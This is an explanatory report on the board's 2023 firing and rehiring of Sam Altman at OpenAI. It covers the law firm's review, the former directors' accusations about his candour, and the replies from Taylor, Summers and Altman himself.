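# How OpenAI and Sam Altman answered the former directors' accounts of his 2023 firing

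## The firing of November 2023 and the law firm's review of it

On 17 November 2023 the board of directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back. Two of the directors who had voted to fire him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board as part of that agreement, and in May 2024 they publicly explained why they stood by the decision. OpenAI, its new directors and Altman have all answered them, in statements ranging from a law firm's review of the firing, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, to Altman's testimony before a jury in May 2026. The review's exact wording matters because later answers rely on it.

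### A nonprofit board and its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any cognitive task a person can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that drew lessons from the affair for founders and investors, called the structure "highly bespoke." The parent was a Delaware nonprofit corporation with charitable tax status. Its directors had a duty to the mission, and the independent directors held no equity. Microsoft had put $13 billion into the company but had no seat on the board.

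The board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chair. The other four voted to fire Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) posted that Friday, they gave their reason in one sentence, without an example. They said that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in its responsibilities.

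According to a newsletter account, *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Altman learned he had been fired on a call that Sutskever had scheduled the evening before, and the directors told Microsoft shortly afterwards. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he never got a specific explanation beyond the board's public statement about candour. He called the prior board's handling of the firing "amateur city", GeekWire reported.

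With so little information, people guessed at the board's reasons. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounted that Sutskever spoke to staff about the board's duity to see that OpenAI's technology benefits humanity, and that some employees took this to mean the company had been moving too fast. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to anything about OpenAI's finances, business, safety, or security and privacy practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) carried the full text. Emmett Shear, who became interim chief executive on Sunday, also denied that the directors had acted over a specific disagreement about safety.

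Lightcap wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that he was passing on what he had gathered from talking to the directors since. He also softened their charge. The directors had attributed the lack of candour to Altman alone, while a breakdown in communication involves both sides and may be nobody's fault. Both parts of his explanation, the list of things the firing was not about and the breakdown in communication, reappeared with small changes in March 2024.

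Hundreds of employees signed an open letter threatening to leave unless Altman and Brockman returned. On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive, but without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened.

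### How the review worked and what it found

Taylor and Summers made up the special committee that oversaw the review. They interviewed several law firms and retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, choosing its lawyers Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, expected the review to help the new board make credible decisions, and Simon Gaugush, a partner at the firm Carlton Fields, said that such investigations can rebuild the faith of employees and investors.

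It is harder to tell whether the review's two overseers, Taylor and Summers, were independent enough of Altman. In a text thread that became an exhibit at the 2026 trial, Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to Microsoft's executives on 21 November 2023. When Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Summers was too "mercurial", Altman answered that he would accept Summers "given my conversations with him", and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". From GeekWire's account, Altman seems to have been accepting a compromise more than choosing friends, and Taylor and Summers have written that the prior board asked them to serve. Still, they joined as part of a deal whose main term was Altman's return, and a finding that he had to go would have undone that deal.

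Over three months, WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. They examined management and governance issues that people had brought to the prior board, and some further issues they identified themselves. On 8 March 2024 the special committee, which was WilmerHale's client, released its own summary of the firm's findings in a few paragraphs at the end of an OpenAI announcement.

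Many of the review's findings favoured Altman. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the prior board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without giving key stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman an opportunity to address its concerns. The directors had believed that firing him would ease internal management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that their decision came from a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", not from worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

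Some findings in the same paragraphs favoured the prior board. WilmerHale concluded that the board's post of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". So the lawyers did not find that the board had cited candour to hide another motive, which many people had suspected at the time. They also found that the directors had "acted within [their] broad discretion" in dismissing Altman.

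In their post of 17 November, the directors referred to a "deliberative review process", and the next morning O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI had pushed Altman out after a review found him lacking in candour. The directors' phrase fits poorly with WilmerHale's finding that there had been no full inquiry. Perhaps the process was only the directors' own deliberation, though most readers in 2023 would have pictured something more formal. The lawyers may have meant to endorse the directors' account of what they decided and why, but not their description of how they reached the decision.

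### What the findings leave undecided

On the day of the summary, Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI had not explained what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust.

WilmerHale's finding that the prior board's post was accurate means only that the directors gave their real reasons for firing Altman. Suppose a club dismisses its treasurer and announces that the committee had concluded he was careless with the accounts. If that was the committee's real reason, the announcement is accurate even if an auditor later finds the accounts in perfect order. OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled the directors or was honest with them.

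"Did not mandate removal" is also a narrower phrase than it sounds. It means that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to fire him, as embezzlement would have. He may have given the board no reason to dismiss him, or his conduct may have fallen in the wide range where one sensible board would keep its chief executive and another would not. People easily read too much into the phrase. Gerut's own report took the review to have found that the board should not have fired Altman, but the summary contains no such finding.

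The prior board had wide discretion partly because it was the board of a nonprofit. At the 2026 trial of the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company, Musk's lawyer questioned an expert witness named Schizer about how nonprofit boards should behave. Schizer said it is appropriate for a board to discharge its chief executive if it determines that he is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. By this standard, the directors needed a considered judgment about the mission, not proof of misconduct. WilmerHale's criticism of their haste and lack of inquiry bears on how well considered that judgment was, even if the firing was within their powers.

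The list of things the firing was not about covers OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but leaves out Altman's statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained of. The finding on safety is also limited, because it concerns only what the decision arose from. A director who thought that a chief executive had given the board wrong information about a safety procedure might well consider that a matter of candour, and could then truthfully tell a lawyer that the vote was not about the safety of any product. Taylor and Summers nonetheless relied on this finding in May 2024 to reject the idea that safety concerns had made the firing necessary, as Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported.

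Based on the findings, the special committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Taylor announced that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that the pair were the right leaders. Those directors included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. He knew the prior board's case firsthand, so his agreement carries some weight, though he may have changed his mind about Altman or only about what was best for the company by then.

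Altman regained his board seat the same day. Three new directors also joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. OpenAI did not indicate which of these measures, if any, were a response to the lawyers' findings.

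### The missing written report

Some observers in 2024 assumed that a full report existed and that OpenAI would not publish it. *An OA update*, a forum post from just before the summary came out, predicted this. It also repeated hearsay that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality and that the inquiry covered only the firing. The claim about scope fits poorly with OpenAI's statement that the lawyers pursued issues of their own. The claim about confidentiality would matter more if true, because employees who spoke to the lawyers were by then working for Altman again.

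In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. It drew on memos by Sutskever and others that amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They found that the review had never produced a written report, a point that Tech Brew highlighted. People close to the inquiry told them that it seemed designed to limit transparency. In a podcast interview, Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that the findings had stayed in oral briefings, whereas WilmerHale had produced long published reports on the collapses of Enron and WorldCom.

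In March 2024, the special committee said it had given WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that many current and former employees and directors had cooperated. There is a reasonable case for keeping the results private. Companies seldom publish such reviews. A company that does can lose the legal privilege that protects its lawyers' work, and witnesses tend to speak less freely when they expect their statements to be published. OpenAI also had a more immediate worry, because Musk had first sued it on 29 February 2024, eight days before the summary appeared. The comparison with Enron and WorldCom is also a little unfair. Both were listed companies that went bankrupt after enormous frauds, and nobody has suggested that WilmerHale found anything of the kind at OpenAI.

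But these are mostly reasons not to publish a report, and only the fear of litigation does much to explain why nobody would write one. A confidential document would have let the other directors judge the evidence for themselves. OpenAI's announcement mentions several briefings by WilmerHale to the special committee and none to the full board. If the findings were only delivered orally, directors who were not in those briefings, including the three who joined that day, had to depend heavily on what Taylor and Summers told them.

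The nature of the case against Altman makes this worse. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said the reporting had found no smoking gun behind the firing, only a build-up of smaller patterns of behaviour that people like Sutskever had come to find disqualifying. Farrow thought the prior board had handled its side poorly and with little transparency. A summary could describe one grave act in a sentence, but a long run of small ones, many of them open to an innocent reading, needs a record of the dates, the documents and Altman's answer to each. Without that record, an outsider can't tell whether the directors' loss of trust was reasonable.

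## The accusations of May 2024 and the replies of Taylor, Summers and Altman

On 26 May 2024 The Economist published an article in which Toner and McCauley defended the firing and argued that AI companies cannot govern themselves. On 28 May the podcast The TED AI Show released an interview in which Toner gave examples of Altman's conduct, followed by a statement from Bret Taylor. Taylor and Larry Summers replied at greater length in The Economist on 30 May. The same day, Altman took a question about the interview at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva.

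Sutskever had already resigned from OpenAI that month, as had Jan Leike, who led the long-term safety team with him and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) recounts that Vox had also revealed that former employees stood to lose vested equity if they broke a promise not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed, and that he hadn't known about this but should have.

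### The claims and the three replies

In The Economist, Toner and McCauley attributed the firing to "long-standing patterns of behaviour" by Altman. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024) reported that they believed these had undermined the board's oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols". They wrote that senior leaders had told the board of "a toxic culture of lying" and behaviour that could be characterised as psychological abuse. They also complained that OpenAI had not shared the law firm's report with staff or the public. Much of the article was about policy. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) quoted their view that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and their call for governments to write rules independently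 of the leading companies.

Toner was more specific on The TED AI Show. In the transcript, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She gave several examples and said there were others she couldn't share. She said that no single example was decisive and that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but that all four directors who fired him eventually concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

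The producers sent Altman a transcript a few hours before they finished the episode, and Taylor replied in his place, saying he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He repeated the review's list of reasons that were not behind the firing, noted that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return, and said the board wanted to move forward. When a reporter asked OpenAI for comment, a spokesperson pointed to the same statement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

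Two days later Taylor and Summers went further, writing that they did "not accept the claims made by Ms Toner and Ms McCauley". They added that Toner and McCauley had given the review ample input, and that its findings had "rejected the idea" that any AI safety concern necessitated Altman's replacement. In six months of almost daily contact with the company, they wrote, Altman had been "highly forthcoming" with them about everything that mattered and always collegial with his managers. The rest of their reply was mostly about policy, and they agreed that AI needs effective regulation. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) noted that they also cited a new safety committee and OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House. Summers left the board in November 2025 over his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz (2025)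 reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*.

Altman appeared by video in Geneva, where Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him whether the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. He praised her for caring about a good outcome from advanced AI, and said he probably didn't want to "get into a line-by-line refutation here". After a few sentences about ChatGPT, Thompson asked if he was going to leave it there. "I think so," Altman said. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024) has his full answer. The Atlantic had signed a content deal with OpenAI the day before, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*.

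Altman answered most of Toner's accusations with one sentence of disagreement. He may have had good reasons to avoid specifics. Musk's first lawsuit was three months old, and few lawyers would want a client to argue over the details of his firing on stage at a conference.

### How the board learned of ChatGPT

Toner's statement that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" drew the fullest response. Taylor and Summers wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 "as a research project", to learn how useful its models were in conversation. Its underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. Altman made the same points in Geneva, saying that OpenAI had called the launch a "low-key research preview" and had not expected what followed. He also said that the company had already "talked a lot with our board about a release plan", which Taylor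 and Summers had not mentioned.

The first two points explain why nobody might have thought to warn the directors, and there is evidence that the launch was low-key. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post that goes through her claims one by one, quotes The Atlantic's report that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, with a highest guess of 100,000. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise that the launch had happened. That detail supports Altman on the question of motive, but it would hardly have reassured a director worried about OpenAI's safety processes.

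The point about GPT-3.5 is weaker. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, answered it in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. The version available since the spring was a tool for programmers to build on, while ChatGPT was a consumer product that typed out its replies word by word, as if a person were writing. Marcus thought the board should have known it was coming.

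Altman's remark about a release plan is ambiguous, though it sounds like a denial. He immediately added that OpenAI had long since finished training GPT-4 and was working out how to release it gradually, so the plan he discussed with the directors may have been mainly about GPT-4. Even if it included a chatbot, the directors could have known that one was planned and still have learned from Twitter that it was live. Altman, Taylor and Summers did not say that anyone told the directors the launch date. Toner's factual claim therefore stood, and the remaining dispute was over how much it mattered.

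Commentators with different sympathies nearly agreed about the claim that Altman did not tell the board before launching ChatGPT. The forum post treats it as true but not clearly serious, unless the board had set a rule about launches that Altman then broke, and nobody has produced such a rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who largely sided with the prior board, thought the failure was a real lapse of process but not very serious by itself. That seems right, since the story is striking because ChatGPT became so famous, and nobody at OpenAI knew in November 2022 that it would.

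### Who owned the Startup Fund

Toner also said that Altman "didn't inform the board that he owned the OpenAI startup fund", while constantly claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Nobody disputes that Altman, not OpenAI or the nonprofit, was the fund's legal owner. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) had reported his ownership that February from federal securities filings. The fund dated from late 2021 and invested in other AI start-ups. By May 2023 it had $175 million in commitments, with Microsoft among its outside investors.

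An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start its Startup Fund quickly and that, given the company's structure, the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". OpenAI had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It ended with a filing of 29 March 2024, which moved control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. OpenAI then said, in a statement carried by Quartz, that the original structure had "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". Altman had done more than lend his name, however, as Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) noted that he had raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions.

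OpenAI gave these explanations before Toner's interview, and neither its directors nor Altman returned to the subject in their May replies. If the statement about Altman's finances is accurate, he had no hidden stake to disclose, and the more damaging half of Toner's accusation is wrong. The forum post's writer thought OpenAI would have taken quite a big risk by lying about this during an investigation by the securities regulator.

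OpenAI explained why the fund was in Altman's name, but did not address the other half of the accusation, which was about whether he had told the board. Directors have an interest in knowing that their chief executive personally controls a fund with the company's name on it, even if he makes no money from it. Axios pointed to one practical reason, which is that Altman might have been able to keep the fund if he had stayed fired. OpenAI did not say whether any contract would have prevented this.

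Toner's wording is also open to question. The forum post's writer searched for a public statement in which Altman denied having any financial interest in OpenAI and couldn't find one. The closest was his remark to a Senate hearing: "I have no equity in OpenAI." Marcus treated this as roughly the claim Toner described, but a person can have a financial interest in a company without owning equity in it. Toner may have been thinking of things Altman told the directors in private, though she gave no example.

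### Safety processes, Toner's seat and the executives' complaints

The accusation about safety may be the most serious, since the board existed to keep OpenAI to its mission. Toner said that "on multiple occasions" Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well these worked or what needed to change. Nobody at OpenAI answered this directly in May 2024. Taylor cited the finding that product safety was not the reason for the firing, but that is a separate question from whether Altman described the safety processes accurately. However, Toner did not name a process, a date or a document in the interview, so Taylor had little to rebut. Several of her accusations came up again under oath in 2026.

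In October 2023 Toner had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's. Altman was angry, and according to Toner he "started lying to other board members" to get her removed. She was vague about this accusation too, and didn't say what the lie was. The forum post collects the likely candidates from the press. The New York Times reported that Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported more cautiously that he had "left a misleading perception" that another director thought Toner should go, which could describe a misunderstanding rather than a lie. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the directors have never published the notes they are said to have compared.

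Altman's only reply to this accusation was his general disagreement in Geneva, where Thompson had asked about ChatGPT, not Toner's board seat. The forum post nonetheless argued that the public evidence slightly favored Altman, partly because at least five of OpenAI's directors had presumably read WilmerHale's report and kept him on. Farrow and Marantz later found that there was no written report, which weakens that argument. A board may also keep a chief executive who it believes misled a colleague if it thinks losing him would be worse.

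Toner's last example was conversations, mostly in October 2023, in which two executives told the directors that they couldn't trust Altman. She said the executives used the phrase "psychological abuse", thought he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence, and sent screenshots of cases in which they believed he had lied or been manipulative. Taylor and Summers replied only that they had found him collegial with his managers.

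Newspapers had named the two executives as Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and both had issued denials, quoted in the forum post. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that Sutskever had approached the board "categorically false". Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the directors to get Altman fired, or had supported their decision. But these denials are narrower than they seem. Murati told staff that individual directors had approached her for feedback on Altman, that she had given it, and that he already knew all of it. Sutskever's lawyer did not deny that his client had voiced concerns, and Sutskever had voted for the firing. The accounts actually conflict over how harsh Murati was, if she was one of the two. Toner said that both executives had since tried to minimise what they told the board.

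### Safety, candour and the new board's own experience

Taylor and Summers made the review sound broader than it was. The summary that OpenAI published in March recorded only that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". In The Economist, they wrote that the review had found that no AI safety concern of any kind had necessitated replacing Altman. They quoted the summary's wording immediately afterwards as support, but it covers only why the directors fired Altman, not whether a safety concern gave them sufficient reason to.

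They could have made a better case from the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A safety failure serious enough to force the board to act would presumably have counted as conduct that mandated removal. But Toner and McCauley argued only that they were right to fire Altman, not that they had to.

Marcus called the argument a strawman, because the prior board had cited Altman's lack of candour and had never said that an immediate safety problem drove it to act. He pointed out that Taylor and Summers did not use the word "candor" and mentioned trust only when discussing software. They also left out the review's explanation of the firing, which was the loss of trust between Altman and the directors. Taylor knew of that explanation. On a call with reporters in March, he had described the affair as "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman" and had said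 that the review found the prior board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Mowshowitz similarly argued that everything in Taylor's podcast statement could be true without contradicting what Toner had said about the board.

The critics overstate this a little. Toner and McCauley had raised safety themselves when they mentioned internal safety protocols and worried about the departure of safety staff, and one of Toner's main examples was about safety processes. A reader could easily have concluded that the directors fired Altman because OpenAI's products were dangerous, and the new board was entitled to correct that. But the former directors' complaint was that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, about safety or anything else. Taylor and Summers answered that only with a general refusal to accept the claims and their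 own good experience of him.

That experience is some evidence in Altman's favour, because people's habits tend to persist, and two prominent outsiders in almost daily contact with a company might notice if its chief executive kept evading them. But Altman had just briefly lost his job over a charge of lacking candour, so he had good reason to be careful with the people reviewing that charge. It is also hard to notice what someone isn't telling you. Toner said the prior board took years to lose faith in Altman because each incident came with a plausible excuse. Even if she was right about him, six months would have been early for a second board to reach the same view. The row over departing employees' equity, which broke that same month, was at least a reason for caution. The Decoder noted that Altman said he hadn't known about the restrictive terms, although he had signed contracts that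 allowed them.

Taylor's figure of 95% shows that the firing had almost no support inside the company, but it is weaker evidence on whether Altman misled the board, since few employees could have known what he told the directors. In their open letter, employees complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations. Toner gave other reasons why they signed: people were told that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, some were about to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, and some feared retaliation. The forum post called these motives plausible and counted the employees' support as only modest evidence against the firing.

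The clearest problem with Toner's account was her claim on the podcast that Altman had been "fired from his previous job at Y Combinator", the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, replied publicly that this was untrue. Graham said he and his colleagues had told Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI's new for-profit arm, and Altman had agreed that they should find a successor. The forum post marks Toner's claim as false and criticises her for not checking it, although one reader objected that such an ultimatum amounts to a firing. Toner also repeated a report that senior staff at Loopt, Altman's first company, had twice asked its board to dismiss him. That report came from anonymous sources, more than ten years after the events.

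The forum post's writer found no "smoking gun" in the interview and ended up with slightly less confidence in Toner's judgment of Altman than before. The writer also found it ironic that Toner and McCauley criticised OpenAI for explaining the review so thinly after giving almost no explanation of the firing themselves. Mowshowitz thought that looking for one decisive incident missed Toner's point that there was a pattern. But the case for a pattern depends on the evidence for each incident. Of those she described in May 2024, the best supported were the two about things Altman hadn't told the board. The alleged lies, which would have mattered most, still rested on her word and on anonymous sources.

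## Altman's own account: "a big failure of governance"

Altman began explaining the firing before Toner and McCauley made their accusations, and has done so several times since. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reported his comments on 8 March 2024, the day he regained his board seat. He told reporters he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained that "people with an agenda" had been leaking information to harm the company. He also apologised in a post on X, quoted by Quartz, writing that when he believed a former board member was harming OpenAI, he "should have handled that situation with more grace and care".

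He didn't name the director, but Toner fits the description, since her paper had angered him the previous October. He apologised for his manner but didn't take back his belief that she was doing harm. That May, Toner accused him of something more serious than bad manners, lying to other directors to get her removed. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying this happened when the board was "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". In his apology, Altman neither admitted nor denied lying to the directors.

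### What he told Lex Fridman

Ten days later the podcaster Lex Fridman released a two-hour conversation with Altman, *#419* (2024). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman called the firing the most painful professional experience of his life. He thought the directors were, on the whole, well-meaning people who had made "suboptimal decisions" under pressure. He said the board had shrunk from nine members to six over about a year, after which "we couldn't agree on who to add", and that few of the remaining directors had much experience of sitting on boards. He also said that the prior board had suggested Summers, and that he thought he had proposed Taylor before the crisis.

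Much later in the conversation, Fridman asked whether Altman trusted himself with the power that would come from building artificial general intelligence first. Altman said that no one person should have total control over OpenAI. He then volunteered that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He admitted that it was now harder to look anyone in the eye and say that the board could just fire him. He said he could "completely defend the specifics" of why he first accepted the decision and later fought it, but he didn't explain them.

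Mowshowitz thought Fridman had drawn a lot of genuine answers out of Altman. The remark about the board's power is probably the best example, because Altman gained nothing by making it.

### "Reflections" and the Bloomberg interview

In early January 2025 Altman published *Reflections*, a long blog post about OpenAI's first nine years. He recalls being in a Las Vegas hotel room on a Friday when the board fired him "by surprise on a video call" and posted its announcement right after the call. He writes that in the days that followed, nobody on his side could get "satisfactory answers" about what had happened or why. He calls the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He wishes he had done things differently and hopes he has become a more thoughtful leader. He says he learned the importance of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience", and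 that good governance takes "a lot of trust and credibility".

The line about answers is a fair description of that weekend. Nadella couldn't get a specific explanation either, and Lightcap had to piece one together from conversations with the directors. But Altman was writing almost fourteen months later. By then WilmerHale had attributed the firing to a loss of trust, Toner had given her examples on a podcast, and Altman had spent ten months on the board that accepted the review. *Reflections* says that the directors fired him but leaves out the reason they gave. Altman doesn't mention candour, the review or any of the accusations, and he doesn't name any of the former directors or say which things he would have done differently.

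He does name two people who helped him, the start-up investor Ron Conway and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. He thanks them in a footnote longer than his account of the firing. He writes that they worked around the clock for days, used "their vast networks for everything needed" and stopped him from making several mistakes. He is "reasonably confident" that OpenAI would have fallen apart without them.

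Altman credited the journalist Josh Tyrangiel with "sort of prompting" the post. He was blunter in an interview with Tyrangiel for Bloomberg at about the same time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #10* quotes the interview at length and disputes much of it. Altman recalled that when two directors called on the Saturday to discuss his return, he first refused and then said he would come back "only if the whole board quits", a demand he now regretted. He said the directors kept assuring him that a deal was almost done, then announced Shear as chief executive on Sunday night, which he called "real deception".

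So Altman was accusing the directors of much the same fault they had found in him. Mowshowitz rejected the accusation, saying that Altman and his allies had set public deadlines the board couldn't meet, and that the board turned to Shear as a stopgap who was quite willing to help bring Altman back. Shear stepped aside within days, which fits that account but doesn't show what the directors had told Altman that Sunday. If they did keep saying "you're coming back", he had some reason to feel misled.

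Even so, Altman was generous about the directors' motives. He said they had acted from "misplaced but genuine conviction". He defended Toner's remark, which people had mocked, that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission, and thought it showed the courage of her convictions. But he also complained of an "old board member leaking fake news to the press", without saying what was false.

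On the candour charge, Altman went further than in *Reflections*. He said he'd had issues with "various board members" over what he saw as conflicts of interest or other problematic behaviour, and that they were unhappy with "the way that I tried to get them off the board". He added that he had learned his lesson. In March 2024 he had apologised over only one director. Mowshowitz noticed that Altman now referred to several, and asked what he had done to make them unhappy. He guessed from press reports that Altman had lied to directors about one another to build a majority. Altman admitted trying to remove directors, which a chief executive may properly do, but did not address the alleged lies.

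He also said he had "a different memory and interpretation" of the claim that he hadn't told the board about ChatGPT. By Mowshowitz's account, Altman added that he had expected the product to do well and had "forced" colleagues to ship it when they thought it wasn't ready. This is slightly at odds with the idea that ChatGPT was a minor research preview that nobody thought worth mentioning. The scale of its success could still have surprised him, as he writes in *Reflections*. But if staff doubted the product was ready, that would be worth telling a board whose job was to oversee safety.

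### What failed

Altman's phrase "failure of governance" could mean that the directors handled the dismissal badly. Most of the detail in *Reflections* and WilmerHale's criticism of the prior board's haste support this reading. So does the account of Mira Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive that weekend. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't moved quickly to bring Altman back, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Still, the directors weren't solely responsible for the danger, which came from employees threatening to leave while Altman was holding out for the whole board to resign.

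A board can also fire someone clumsily for a good reason. The poor handling bears on the candour charge only because the directors voted without first putting their concerns to Altman and hearing his answers. That is a reason to be less sure of their conclusion, but it isn't evidence that he was candid.

Altman's remarks to Fridman point to a different failure, in OpenAI's structure. The directors were entitled to fire him, but their decision lasted four days. Earlier in the same interview, Altman had made nearly the opposite complaint. He said that a company's directors usually answer to shareholders, whereas a nonprofit's directors "don't really answer to anyone but themselves", and that he would like OpenAI's board to answer to the world as a whole. Both complaints can be true, since the prior board legally answered to almost nobody but in practice needed the consent of employees and investors.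 But they call for different remedies. OpenAI needs a check on its board if directors are too unaccountable, and a stronger check on its chief executive if they can't remove him.

By January 2025, Altman's written account no longer included the worry about a board that couldn't enforce its decision. Conway and Chesky, who were not OpenAI directors, had helped reverse the board's decision, and *Reflections* presents this as a rescue. Altman could have returned to the subject in November 2026, when an interviewer asked him whether Jensen Huang should go back to the chipmaker Nvidia. The interviewer remarked that a letter backing Huang looked copied from the one Altman's supporters had written in 2023. *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman said he felt strong empathy for Huang and remembered his own ouster, but didn't know enough to answer.

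This makes the question of whether Altman was honest with the directors more important, though it doesn't settle it. A board that can't in practice dismiss its chief executive has to govern mostly by persuading him, and for that it needs him to tell the directors what is going on.

Altman could also mean that he failed in his own duties to the board, which is the only reading on which he concedes anything about candour. "Myself included" fits this reading, but he was one of the six directors, so he might instead be blaming himself for letting the board shrink, or for how he behaved during the negotiations. The sentence about "trust and credibility" comes closest to the prior board's complaint, but he doesn't say who had lost trust in whom.

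He was more revealing with Tyrangiel, telling him, "I don't think I was doing things that were sneaky." He conceded only that, with OpenAI moving so quickly, "the board did not understand the full picture". Mowshowitz thought the denial clearly false. The concession is more substantial than it looks, because outside directors mostly rely on the chief executive for information, and someone can fail to be "consistently candid" by leaving things out in a hurry, without meaning to deceive. That would account fairly well for the ChatGPT launch and perhaps for the Startup Fund, but not for the lies that Toner alleged.

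To back up his denial, Altman suggested asking any current board member whether he had ever done anything sneaky, a remark that Futurism also reported. But only D'Angelo had served with him on the board before the firing, so the other members could speak only about his conduct since then.

### Whether OpenAI's governance became stronger

In *Reflections*, Altman credited many people with building "a stronger system of governance" for OpenAI. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed, pointing out that the directors who had challenged Altman left at Altman's insistence. He also believed that Altman had then buried the investigation. He asked why anyone should trust the new structure and, if it depended on Altman personally, what Altman had done to earn that trust.

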